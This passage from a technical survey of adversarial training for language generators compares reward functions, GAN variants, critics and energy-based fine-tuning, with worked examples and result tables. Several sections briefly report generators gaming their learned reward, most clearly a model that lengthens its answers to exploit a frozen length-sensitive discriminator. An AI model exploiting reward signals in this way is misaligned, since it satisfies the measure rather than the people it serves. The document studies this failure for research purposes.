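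where $\sigma$ is the function that squashes a number into the range from 0 to 1. In a batch of four, the new rewards are always 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.002. It makes no difference whether the discriminator's scores were 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 or 0.004, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. The mean and variance of the rewards therefore stay constant throughout training, much as they do in GRPO. Unlike GRPO, the formula also discards the distances between scores, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

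### Weights that recover likelihood training

Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, started from the formula for the optimal discriminator. Rearranging it gives

$$\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

Their system, MaliGAN, weights each generated sample by $D/(1-D)$ instead of $D$. If the discriminator is optimal, the generator's average update becomes

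$$\sum_x p_{\text{gen}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{real}}(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of likelihood training, so a perfect discriminator would let the generator follow that gradient using only its own samples.

Likelihood training computes the same gradient directly from real text, with less noise, but Che and colleagues hoped that training the generator on its own output would help. They also expected less overfitting, since a generator that had fitted the noise in its training data would produce odd sentences that the discriminator could detect. They proved that the update still reduces the forward KL divergence with an imperfect discriminator, provided that its scores all lie between ½ and the optimal values and the batch is large enough.

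When the discriminator dominates, all the weights $r_i = D(x_i)/(1-D(x_i))$ are tiny, so MaliGAN compares them within a batch:

$$w_i = \frac{r_i}{\text{mean}(r)} - b$$

The baseline $b$ rises slowly from 0 to 1 during training. The paper states that the weights sum to zero at $b = 1$, but this is true only if they are divided by their average, not by their sum as in the paper's formula. Using the average, two samples with scores of 0.002 and 0.001 get final weights of +0.33 and −0.33 at $b = 1$, so the update no longer shrinks with the scores.

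A different problem on long texts is that the generator can learn almost entirely from one sample. In the earlier example with strings of 1,600 bits, three typical generated strings had logits of −4, −8 and −12. Each string's ratio is about 55 times the next one's, so the first string gets 98% of the total weight. Che and colleagues recognised this risk. In the full version of MaliGAN, the generator completes the opening of a real sentence many times, and MaliGAN compares only completions of the same opening. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, they began with openings of 30 words and shortened them by five words at a time.

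The full version reached a perplexity of 123.8 on unseen sentences, compared with 138.2 for likelihood training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The two methods have the same objective in theory, so the gain probably came from less overfitting. A likelihood-trained model with stronger regularisation might have done as well.

### Competing with an earlier self

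A beginner who plays only against a grandmaster loses every game, and the results carry little information. Self-adversarial learning (SAL), the method of Zhou and colleagues, instead compares the generator's new sentences with its own earlier ones. The discriminator receives two sentences and estimates the probabilities that the first is better, worse or indistinguishable in quality. The reward is

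$$w_{>}\,P(\text{better}) + w_{<}\,P(\text{worse})$$

where $w_{>}$ is positive and $w_{<}$ is negative. An indistinguishable pair earns nothing. The generator can therefore earn a reward for progress while its text is still easy to recognise. The method should also discourage repetition, because a favourite sentence soon meets copies of itself among the earlier samples and earns zero.

The discriminator has to learn which of two generated sentences is better, but in its basic training pairs, a real sentence counts as better than a generated one, and any two generated sentences count as indistinguishable. If it trained on only these pairs, it would learn to give every new sentence a reward of zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore added pairs of samples from the generator's pretraining, counting a sample from a late stage as better than one from an early stage.

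The SAL paper tested the parts of its method on synthetic sequences of 20 tokens, using a combined measure of quality and variety on which lower is better. The full method scored 14.29. Comparing new samples with real ones instead of earlier ones raised the score to 14.65, and removing the "indistinguishable" option raised it to 14.85. Comparing only with the latest samples, without the store of older ones, raised it less, to 14.41.

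### Which early gains survived?

Zhou and colleagues also reran the older methods five times each. The synthetic column in the table below is the sum of two losses. One rises when the generated sequences are less plausible, and the other rises when the generator gives low probability to sequences from the source. The perplexity columns measure how poorly a separate language model predicts the generated text. Lower is better except for the human ratings, which run from 1 to 5.

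| Method | Synthetic | Captions, perplexity | News, perplexity | News, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 15.02 | 338 | 703 | 2.35 |
| SeqGAN | 15.00 | 307 | 744 | 2.19 |
| RankGAN | 15.01 | 391 | 975 | 2.05 |
| MaliGAN | 15.03 | 344 | 825 | 2.24 |
| SAL | 14.29 | 231 | 613 | 2.65 |

RankGAN again produced more plausible sequences than likelihood training, with a loss of 8.42 against 9.05. But its loss on real sequences rose from 5.96 to 7.14, so it had gained quality by giving up variety. At their best balance of quality and variety, all three older GANs only matched likelihood training. On news, where sentences were longer, they fell behind it on both measures of quality. Zhou and colleagues blamed reward sparsity, since longer text was easier to recognise. They left LeakGAN out of the main comparison because it mostly changes the generator's architecture.

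SAL's advantage is harder to judge because its inventors ran the test. Its text was less varied than that of the likelihood-trained model. Fréchet distance uses sentence features to compare a whole collection of generated text with a collection of real text. On news, it was 0.137 for SAL and 0.079 for likelihood training, which came closest to real text by that measure. Lowering the softmax temperature also improves quality but reduces variety, so SAL's better ratings alone don't show that it learned a better model.

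### A reward for every word

RankGAN and SAL used SeqGAN's rollouts to give each word its own reward, and MaliGAN estimated its ratios the same way. The rollouts took so much computation that Che and colleagues dropped Penn Treebank sentences longer than 35 words.

LeakGAN gives the generator more than a number. The last layer of its discriminator computes a vector of features $f$ and converts it into a score. LeakGAN passes this vector, computed on the unfinished text, to the generator after every word. One part of the generator, the manager, turns the vector into a goal $g$, a direction in which the features should move. A second part, the worker, picks the next word with that goal as an input. After word $t$, the worker's reward is

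$$r_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(f_t - f_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big)$$

which is high if the latest words moved the features in the directions that the manager chose.

Guo and colleagues reported better results than earlier systems on synthetic sequences of 20 and 40 tokens, and on news, captions and Chinese poems. The worker's reward can stay informative even when the discriminator rejects every text. However, the manager learns which directions to choose from the discriminator's scores for completed texts. If those scores don't distinguish good text from bad, the manager has no basis for choosing good directions, and the worker gets detailed feedback on how well it follows arbitrary ones.

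More frequent rewards also give the generator more opportunities to exploit the discriminator, as in Fanconi and colleagues' experiments with a reward for every token.

### The reward function and the divergence

The function that turns $D$ into a reward also decides which gap between real and generated text the generator learns to close. Let $r = p_{\text{real}}/p_{\text{gen}}$. Many common measures of the gap are f-divergences, which have the form

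$$\sum_x p_{\text{gen}}(x)\,f(r(x))$$

for some convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. Damani and colleagues worked out the average reward under an optimal discriminator for several reward functions, and showed which divergence falls as that average rises.

A policy gradient, however, holds the discriminator fixed during each update, which changes the answer. Differentiating the sum with respect to $p_{\text{gen}}$ gives $f(r) - r f'(r)$, so a fixed reward $R$ reduces the divergence if $R = r f'(r) - f(r)$, up to a constant. In the table, "blend" means a half-and-half mixture of real and generated text.

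| Reward | Divergence implied by the average reward | Divergence that one update reduces |
|---|---|---|
| $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | Reverse KL | Reverse KL |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | KL from generated text to the blend | Jensen–Shannon |
| $D$ | Vincze–Le Cam | KL from real text to the blend |
| $\frac{D}{1-D}$ | None | Forward KL |

MaliGAN's weights, in the last row, are $p_{\text{real}}/p_{\text{gen}}$. Their average over generated text is 1 whatever the generator does, so the average reward can't measure progress, but each update still follows the likelihood gradient. The first and last rows use the same discriminator, but of the two, only the last row's reward penalizes the generator for missing parts of real text.

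Damani and colleagues chose $D$ for practical reasons. An answer that fails their pass-or-fail check earns zero. If the reward were the logit, a correct answer that the discriminator recognised as generated would earn less than zero, so the generator would do better by failing. $D$ is always positive, which avoids this, and it never exceeds 1, which limits the noise in the updates. It does go flat if the discriminator dominates, but they stopped updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reached 80%.

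### An automatic search

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a language model to search for a better reward function. GPT-4.1-mini wrote new candidates by combining existing ones. The researchers trained a game-playing agent with each candidate and measured how closely its behaviour matched an expert's. After about 200 candidates, the best function was

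$$R(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(s)\,[\tanh(s) + 1] = \sigma(s)\,\sigma(2s)$$

where $s$ is the discriminator's logit. They called the resulting method Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL).

Every test used small video games or simulated robots, and none used text. On the game used for the search, DAIL scored 12.5% higher than the best existing function, $-\log(1-D)$. It also did better on two other games and on most measures for the robots. Plain $D$ did worse than DAIL's function on the game used for the search. By the rule above, any reward that rises with $D$ reduces some f-divergence, because $f''(r) = R'(r)/r$ is then never negative. This conflicts with Chirra and colleagues' statement that their function matches no valid f-divergence and so lacks theoretical guarantees. The guarantee is weak anyway, since it assumes an optimal discriminator.

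DAIL's reward function would probably suit a language GAN badly. It is nearly flat for logits below about −1.8, and Chirra and colleagues thought this helped because the function ignored near-random behaviour. Most of their agents' logits lay between −1 and 0, but a typical string in the 1,600-bit example had a logit of −8, for which the reward would be about $4 \times 10^{-11}$. With a dominant discriminator, the function would flatten the rewards even more than $D$ does.

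### RARO and the value of a tie

Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), developed by Cai and colleagues, is the best-tested recent version of a comparative reward. In RARO, a single language model is both the policy, which answers questions, and the critic.

In the first design, the critic read one answer and labelled it as the expert's or the policy's. The policy received a reward of 1 if the critic labelled its answer as the expert's and 0 otherwise. Once the policy is as good as the expert, the critic can do no better than chance, so the policy's rewards are coin flips. These rewards are far from flat, since they vary as much as rewards between 0 and 1 can, but the variation is unrelated to the answers. It therefore pushes the policy in random directions after it has already matched the expert. Even before that point, the critic's task is hard, because judging a single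 answer to a maths problem may require solving the problem.

RARO's critic instead sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer side by side and picks the expert's or declares a tie.

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

With these settings, which are used for the maths tasks, a critic with a 70% chance of identifying the expert's answer should pick one, for an average reward of 0.7. If its chance is only 52%, it gets a higher reward by declaring a tie. When the two answers are equally good, the critic should always declare a tie. Every answer from the policy then gets 0.6, and the policy stops changing instead of drifting at random. Comparing answers in pairs wouldn't achieve this without the tie option, because a critic forced to choose between two equally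 good answers can only guess at random. Generative Adversarial Distillation also compares answers in pairs, but its critic cannot declare a tie.

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 maths problems. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.9 points.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
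| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason before its verdict | 35.9% |
| No replay of older answers | 35.4% |
| *Likelihood training on expert answers* | 35.7% |

Removing the tie option cost 2.7 points, which is about one standard error of the difference if the two results are independent. This is at best suggestive evidence that the option helps, though Zhou and colleagues found a similar result in 2020. The training curves fit the explanation better than the final accuracies do. The policy's reward was much noisier when the critic judged single answers. Without replay, the critic's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 steps, until the critic chose a tie every time.

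In the full version, the critic ended up calling a tie about 70% of the time. If the policy's accuracy on training problems was close to its final 41%, many of those ties must have involved wrong answers, each of which still received a reward of 0.6.

Cai and colleagues compared RARO with other methods that learn from expert answers without an automatic check. Where a check was available, they also trained a model directly on it. In the Countdown task, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. For the poetry task, GPT-5 wrote a short prompt to fit each published poem in a set. The score is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the original.

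| Task | Model size | Best alternative | RARO | Training on an automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 7B | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | not possible |

The gains of 13.7, 8.2 and 19.1 points are large, and on Countdown the learned reward worked nearly as well as the automatic check. On DeepMath, the gain was only 3.6 points for the 1.5B model and 6.0 for a 3B model. RARO also took more steps than training with the automatic check, because the critic had to learn how to judge answers.

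Poetry was the least stable task. The rewards of both policy and critic oscillated, which Cai and colleagues compared to image GANs whose discriminators rely on temporary quirks in the generator's output. The reward for ties may have contributed. For poetry, a tie earned the critic 0.5, the same as it would get on average by guessing, so an unsure critic had no reason to prefer a tie. They tested different tie rewards only on DeepMath.

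### What rescaling can't restore

No function of the discriminator's score can separate two samples that received the same score. If the function always rises with the score, it also can't correct the order when the discriminator scores a worse sample above a better one. LeakGAN's formula, like GRPO, magnifies small differences between scores even when those differences are noise. Che and colleagues argued that MaliGAN can always learn something if some samples in a batch are better than others, but this holds only if the discriminator scores the better samples higher.

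Zhou and colleagues tested something close to this limit. They kept an ordinary real-or-generated discriminator and used its scores for other generated samples as the baseline, so the generator learned from differences between its own samples. This scored 15.01, the same as likelihood training. SAL did better with a discriminator also trained on other comparisons, including those between early and late samples.

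RARO's critic depends on information in the same way. When Cai and colleagues stopped it from reasoning before its verdict, it labeled every pair a tie, regardless of the quality of the answers. Every answer received a reward of 0.6, and the policy stopped learning. Scaling up the rewards would not have helped, because they would still have been equal.

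## Do Wasserstein, feature-matching and optimal-transport critics avoid the problem?

Other researchers used critics that measure how far generated text is from real text, rather than estimating whether a text is real. In principle, that distance shrinks as the generator improves, even while a classifier could still identify every generated sample.

### A distance that doesn't go flat

Suppose every real sample is the number 0 and every generated sample is the number $\theta$. The two distributions don't overlap unless $\theta$ is exactly 0, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ whether $\theta$ is 5 or 0.01. This is an extreme case of the non-overlap that Arjovsky and Bottou studied in image GANs.

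The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Here all the probability travels a distance of $|\theta|$, so the Wasserstein distance is 5 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Its slope has size 1 everywhere except at $\theta = 0$, so the generator has a gradient to follow whenever the two distributions differ.

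A critic $D$ can estimate this distance from samples. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, start from the formula

$$W = \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{real}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[D(x)], \qquad |D(x) - D(y)| \le \|x - y\|$$

The condition on the right is the Lipschitz constraint, which stops the score from changing faster than the input does. When $\theta = 5$, one optimal critic is $D(x) = -x$, which gives real samples 0 and generated samples −5. Without the constraint, the critic could widen that gap without limit by multiplying its scores. The constraint makes the score change gradually between the two points, so the generator can follow the slope. A stronger critic then helps the generator, and Gulrajani and colleagues updated theirs five times for each generator update by default.

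The first Wasserstein GANs enforced the constraint by clipping every weight in the critic to a narrow range. Gulrajani and colleagues found that this produced overly simple critics and made gradients explode or vanish in deep networks. They replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the critic's loss:

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x})\| - 1)^2\big]$$

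Each $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one, and $\lambda$ is 10. The penalty pushes the critic's slope towards 1 only at these points, because checking it everywhere would be impossible.

The method worked well on images. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen GAN architectures with both the standard loss and the new one. At a moderate quality threshold, 147 architectures succeeded only with the new loss, 42 succeeded with both, and none succeeded only with the standard loss.

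### One-hot and softmax vectors

The generator can learn from the critic's gradient only if that gradient flows back through the text, and sampling words blocks it. These systems therefore don't sample during training. The generator passes the critic its softmax probabilities at each position, while real text enters as one-hot vectors, with a 1 for the actual word and 0 for every other. If the vocabulary is "cat", "dog" and "sat", a real "cat" is (1, 0, 0), and the generator's attempt might be (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

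A critic can tell real vectors from generated ones without learning anything about language, because only real vectors contain an exact 1. In *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, Rajeswar, Subramanian and colleagues (2017) recognised this risk but argued that a Wasserstein critic would still give good gradients. The example supports their argument, because the distance to "cat" is 0.37 from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) but only 0.02 from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), so the generator makes measurable progress as it puts more probability on one word. An ordinary discriminator could reject both vectors with equal confidence.

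But a generator that puts nearly all its probability on one word doesn't necessarily produce good text. Suppose the next word in real text is "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time. With a three-word vocabulary, a likelihood-trained model should output (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is 0.71 away from the one-hot vector for either word. To bring the Wasserstein distance to zero, the generator has to put all its probability on one word, with its random input determining which. The critic therefore penalises a vector that would be a perfect prediction in an ordinary language model.

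The gradient also weakens as it passes back through the softmax when the generator gives one word nearly all the probability. With two words, the softmax scales the gradient by $p(1-p)$, as in the earlier two-text example, and this factor is near 0 once $p$ is close to 1. *Adversarial Text Generation via Feature-Mover's Distance* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2018) reports that the gradients of Wasserstein GANs still vanish after a few iterations on text, with either weight clipping or the gradient penalty, and this scaling may help explain why.

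### Characters, grammars and short sentences

Gulrajani and colleagues trained a convolutional network on sentences from a large news collection to generate 32 characters at once. It learned roughly what English looks like but made frequent spelling errors, as in "It was not the annuas were plogr". They couldn't get comparable results with the standard GAN loss, and they doubted whether their approach would scale beyond a toy model.

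Rajeswar and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They generated 100,000 sentences of 5 tokens and another 100,000 of 11 tokens from an artificial grammar, trained several GANs on them, and checked how many of the generators' sentences obeyed the grammar.

| Loss | Valid at 5 tokens | Valid at 11 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 99% | 0% |
| Wasserstein, clipped weights | 94% | 98% |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 99% | 96% |
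| Standard GAN, gradient penalty | 99% | 96% |

The standard GAN failed completely on the longer sentences, but adding a gradient penalty made it work. The limit on the critic's slope may therefore matter more than the Wasserstein distance itself. The comparison is imperfect because the generator in the last row also had an extra connection that fed its previous output into its next step.

The 11-token sentences used a vocabulary of only 45 tokens. For news text with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, Rajeswar and colleagues published samples ranging from "An opposition was growing in China" to "Everyone shares that Miller seems converted President as Democrat". Their recurrent networks needed a curriculum that began with five-word sentences and lengthened them one word at a time.

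They also scored their generated Chinese poems with BLEU-2, which measures how many of their short character sequences also occur in real poems. On five-character lines, their best model scored 0.878, compared with 0.762 for MaliGAN and 0.693 for likelihood training. But like SeqGAN's plausibility measure, this kind of score ignores variety, as Caccia and colleagues pointed out.

In *Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training*, Press, Bar and colleagues (2017) replaced Gulrajani and colleagues' convolutional networks with recurrent ones, which keep earlier characters in memory as they write each new one. The basic version produced strings of repeated letters and question marks. They then lengthened the sequences gradually, mixed different lengths in each batch, and gave the generator the start of a real sequence so that it had to supply only the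 last character. The table shows the percentage of generated words and phrases that also appeared in unseen news text.

| System | Single words | Two-word phrases | Four-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and colleagues' model | 64.4 | 25.9 | 0.4 |
| Recurrent, basic | 28.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Recurrent, all three changes | 87.7 | 54.1 | 3.8 |
| The same model, writing 64 characters | 87.5 | 51.3 | 1.7 |

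Press and colleagues' best model wrote mostly real words, but its sentences made little sense ("Researchers have played people a"). Part of the improvement came from supplying real openings, which turns the task into predicting the next character, much as in likelihood training. The researchers acknowledged that this could bring exposure bias back. They also got better results from updating the generator five times as often as the critic, the reverse of what the Wasserstein theory recommends. They did not compare their models with a likelihood-trained one.

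### TextGAN and matched features

The distance between one-hot vectors ignores meaning. Any two different words are 1.41 apart, so "cat" is as far from "dog" as it is from "of". Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation*, give the example of "a boy is swimming" and "boy is swimming". The two sentences mean the same thing, but none of their words match when compared position by position.

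Their system, TextGAN, instead compares sentences by the features that its discriminator computes just before its verdict, 900 numbers per sentence. The generator's only goal is to make its sentences' features follow the same distribution as those of real sentences. TextGAN measures the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two real sentences, and $y$ and $y'$ those of two generated ones, then

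$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)], \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The kernel $k$ measures similarity. It is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for features much further apart than the bandwidth $\sigma$, so the discrepancy is large when sentences are more similar to others from their own source than to sentences from the other source.

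In theory, MMD penalises mode collapse. Suppose there is a single feature, which is 0 for half the real sentences and 2 for the rest, and a collapsed generator always produces 1. The averages match, so a method that compared only averages would miss the collapse. With $\sigma = 1$, the average similarity is 0.57 among real sentences, 1 among generated ones and 0.61 between the two groups, so $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 0.35.

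The bandwidth has to suit the data. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the similarity between the two groups is practically zero and $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is 1.5 whether the generator produces 1 or 0.9, so the signal is flat again. Zhang and colleagues set their bandwidths close to the typical distance between the features of real sentences.

TextGAN's features also change during training. The discriminator learns features that separate real from generated sentences, that reveal the random input behind each generated sentence, and that make the MMD as large as possible. Zhang and colleagues argued that this would direct the generator to the features that were currently hardest for it to imitate, whereas an earlier method had fixed its features in advance.

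On sentences from books and scientific abstracts, TextGAN scored 0.13 on BLEU-4, compared with 0.09 for a version that matched only average features and 0.04 for SeqGAN. The features of its generated sentences had averages and covariances close to those of real sentences, yet the discriminator still gave the generated sentences only about a 5% chance of being real. The discriminator still dominated, but the generator's learning signal no longer depended on that probability.

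In 2018, the developers of SeqGAN and LeakGAN compared several systems on news text, and TextGAN's samples were highly repetitive. Its Self-BLEU-5, which measures how much a model's samples repeat one another's phrases, was 0.96, where 1 means complete repetition. This is surprising for a method designed to prevent collapse. One possible reason is that each update compared only 256 sentences, too few to estimate a distribution over 900 features reliably. Zhang and colleagues recognised this limitation and also tried compressing the features to 200.

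### FM-GAN and the transport of features

Chen and colleagues' system, FM-GAN, applies the earth mover's distance to sentence features. It takes a batch of $m$ real and $n$ generated sentences and computes the cost $c_{ij}$ of matching real sentence $i$ with generated sentence $j$, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features. The feature-mover's distance is the cost of the cheapest complete matching:

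$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the share of the total that moves between $i$ and $j$. The constraints require the plan to use every sentence equally. Suppose a batch has one real weather report, one real film review and two generated weather reports.

| Cost of matching | Generated report 1 | Generated report 2 |
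|---|---|---|
| Real weather report | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Real film review | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Matching each generated sentence to the nearest real one would pair both with the weather report, at an average cost of 0.15. But the weather report can take only half the total mass, so one generated report has to match the film review. The optimal plan pairs report 1 with the weather report and report 2 with the review, at a cost of 0.45. This higher cost penalizes the generator for never writing film reviews.

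FM-GAN has no bandwidth to choose, but its training signal can still nearly vanish. Its feature extractor is trained to maximize the distance between real and generated sentences. If it mapped every real sentence to one direction and every generated sentence to the opposite one, the cost between any real and generated sentence would be 2, the maximum, and a small change to a sentence's features would barely change that cost. The extractor can also still use format to separate the two, because it receives generated words as weighted averages of word vectors and real words as exact vectors.

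Chen and colleagues tested their critic in an existing code-breaking system, CipherGAN, without changing anything else, and accuracy rose from 75.7% to 77.2%. In a system that rewrites restaurant reviews with the opposite sentiment, the new critic raised the share of successful rewrites from 80.6% to 89.8%.

On news text, human judges gave FM-GAN's sentences an average of 3.72 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for LeakGAN, 3.03 for TextGAN, 2.54 for likelihood training and 4.21 for real sentences. Some of FM-GAN's lead may come from always picking the most probable word, so that its only randomness is in its input. This probably makes its text safer, as a low softmax temperature does. When Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature, likelihood training achieved better combinations of quality and variety than FM-GAN, even though FM-GAN's developers had supplied their best model for the test.

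### Energy-based fine-tuning

In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) brought feature matching to large pretrained models and removed the adversary. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), freezes a copy of the language model before training starts. This copy turns any text into a long vector of features taken from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network.

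For each opening taken from real text, the model writes four short continuations. If $\phi(y)$ is the feature vector of the real continuation and $\phi(\hat{y}_j)$ that of the model's continuation $j$, the reward is

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat{y}_j)\cdot\phi(y) \;-\; \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{j' \ne j} \phi(\hat{y}_j)\cdot\phi(\hat{y}_{j'})$$

where $n$ is 4. The first term rewards similarity to the real continuation, and the second penalises similarity to the model's other attempts. The model learns by policy gradient from sampled words, so real and generated text enter the feature network in the same format.

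Suppose an opening has two equally common real continuations, A and B, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model writes A 90% of the time. The average reward is $2(0.5) - 2(0.9) = -0.8$ for A and $2(0.5) - 2(0.1) = +0.8$ for B. Both rewards move towards zero as the model shifts towards B, and reach it when the model writes each continuation half the time. In practice, EBFT also rescales the features so that a few don't dominate.

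Jelassi and colleagues tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 100,000 programming questions and answers. The table shows each method's best results, averaged over three sets of programming problems. The last column is the likelihood loss on unseen answers.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 16 attempts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Likelihood training | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
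| Reward for passing unit tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

EBFT did slightly better than training directly on unit tests, even without checking whether programs worked. It also reached a lower loss than likelihood training, which minimises that loss directly. Some EBFT runs included a small amount of likelihood training, but the loss fell to about 0.25 even without it. Jelassi and colleagues attributed the lower loss to the rescaled features, which make their objective approximate the KL divergence once the model is close to real text. Less overfitting could also explain it, as with MaliGAN.

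The gains held for models of up to 7 billion parameters, but one pass through the programming data took about 36 hours, compared with half an hour for likelihood training.

### What fixed features gain and lose

With fixed features, there is no opposing network to become too strong, forget old mistakes or make the generator swing back and forth. The reward still responds to the generator, because a continuation's reward falls as it becomes more common, whereas a frozen discriminator would keep giving it the same score. When Jelassi and colleagues trained without likelihood and removed the term that penalises similarity, the loss on real text rose and the model solved fewer problems.

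However, fixed features can't adapt to a flaw they don't capture. EBFT also matches only average features, so in the example with feature values of 0 and 2, a generator that always produced 1 would receive no penalty. Such coincidences should be rarer with thousands of features, and Jelassi and colleagues hypothesised that their features were nearly rich enough for matching averages to imply matching distributions.

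It's less clear why the method works so well. Replacing the feature network's weights with random ones did only modest harm, and a 7-billion-parameter feature network was no better than the 1.5-billion one. The gains may therefore depend less on what the features represent than on comparing whole continuations. On raw code without questions, EBFT and likelihood training gave almost the same feature-matching loss (0.320 and 0.321), but EBFT solved 54.8% of problems in one attempt, compared with 50.4% for likelihood training. Closer matching, at least by that measure, can't explain the difference.

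Adaptive critics can detect properties that nobody specified. In Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing task, training on unit tests alone led the model to rewrite whole programs. With the discriminator, its changes were about as small as a person's, and accuracy still rose from 50% to 65%. Fixed features would have encouraged small changes only if they captured the size of an edit.

Jelassi and colleagues didn't test adaptive features, so their results don't show whether those would work better. They also trained on continuations of only 8 tokens, or 4 for translation, which give a discriminator much less evidence than longer text would. EBFT kept its advantage in feature matching when they evaluated longer continuations, but they haven't tested training on the long outputs where discriminators are strongest.

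## Why do generators settle on short, repetitive or generic text?

A discriminator lowers the reward for an overused continuation only after its next round of training. Until then, the generator maximizes its reward by repeating whatever currently scores highest. Energy-based fine-tuning avoids this delay because it lowers a continuation's reward as soon as the model overuses it.

### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

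The generator's average reward is $\sum_x p(x)R(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of generating text $x$ and $R(x)$ is that text's score. This average can't exceed the highest score, so putting all the probability on the top-scoring text maximizes it. Suppose there are only three texts, with scores of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. Generating each a third of the time gives an average reward of 0.50, while generating only the first gives 0.55. The generator therefore maximizes its reward by dropping the other two texts completely, even though their scores are nearly as high.

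An entropy bonus changes the optimum. Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, is higher when the probability is more spread out. If the generator maximises its average reward plus $\tau H(p)$, the best distribution is $p(x) \propto \exp(R(x)/\tau)$.

| Weight $\tau$ | Text scoring 0.55 | Text scoring 0.50 | Text scoring 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
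| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that an entropy bonus or a KL penalty keeps every option's probability above zero, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The guarantee is weak because, with a weight of 0.01, the generator can still write the same text 99% of the time.

A single update moves only part of the way to the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the path for a softmax over whole outcomes. The raw score of outcome $i$ rises at the rate $p_i(R_i - \bar{R})$, where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward. Say texts A and B both score 0.55 and C scores 0.45, and the generator writes them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The average is 0.53, so A's raw score rises at 0.010 and B's at only 0.006. A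 pulls ahead of an equally good text because the generator already wrote it more often. (Sinha and colleagues state that this happens even when all rewards are equal, but then $R_i - \bar{R}$ is zero everywhere and nothing moves, apart from sampling noise.)

One remedy divides each reward by the outcome's frequency within the group of samples. This works when outcomes recur, but two long texts are almost never identical. When no two texts in a group match, they all have the same frequency, so all the rewards grow by the same factor and GRPO's standardisation removes that factor. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes the same narrowing in language models tuned on expected reward alone, so the problem isn't specific to adversarial training.

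*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) shows what a generator does when its discriminator is fixed. The discriminator scores an answer on only eight features, including its length and ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. After the first fit, it scored longer answers as more like the expert's. With the discriminator frozen at that point, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the expert's averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator nearly always scored the model's answers above the expert's. With repeated refitting, length stayed near 648 tokens, and the model beat its original version in 86% of decided comparisons, compared with 58% when the discriminator was frozen. When length was removed from the features, freezing made almost no difference (84% against 85%), so the damage came from the model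 exploiting length.

### The chase

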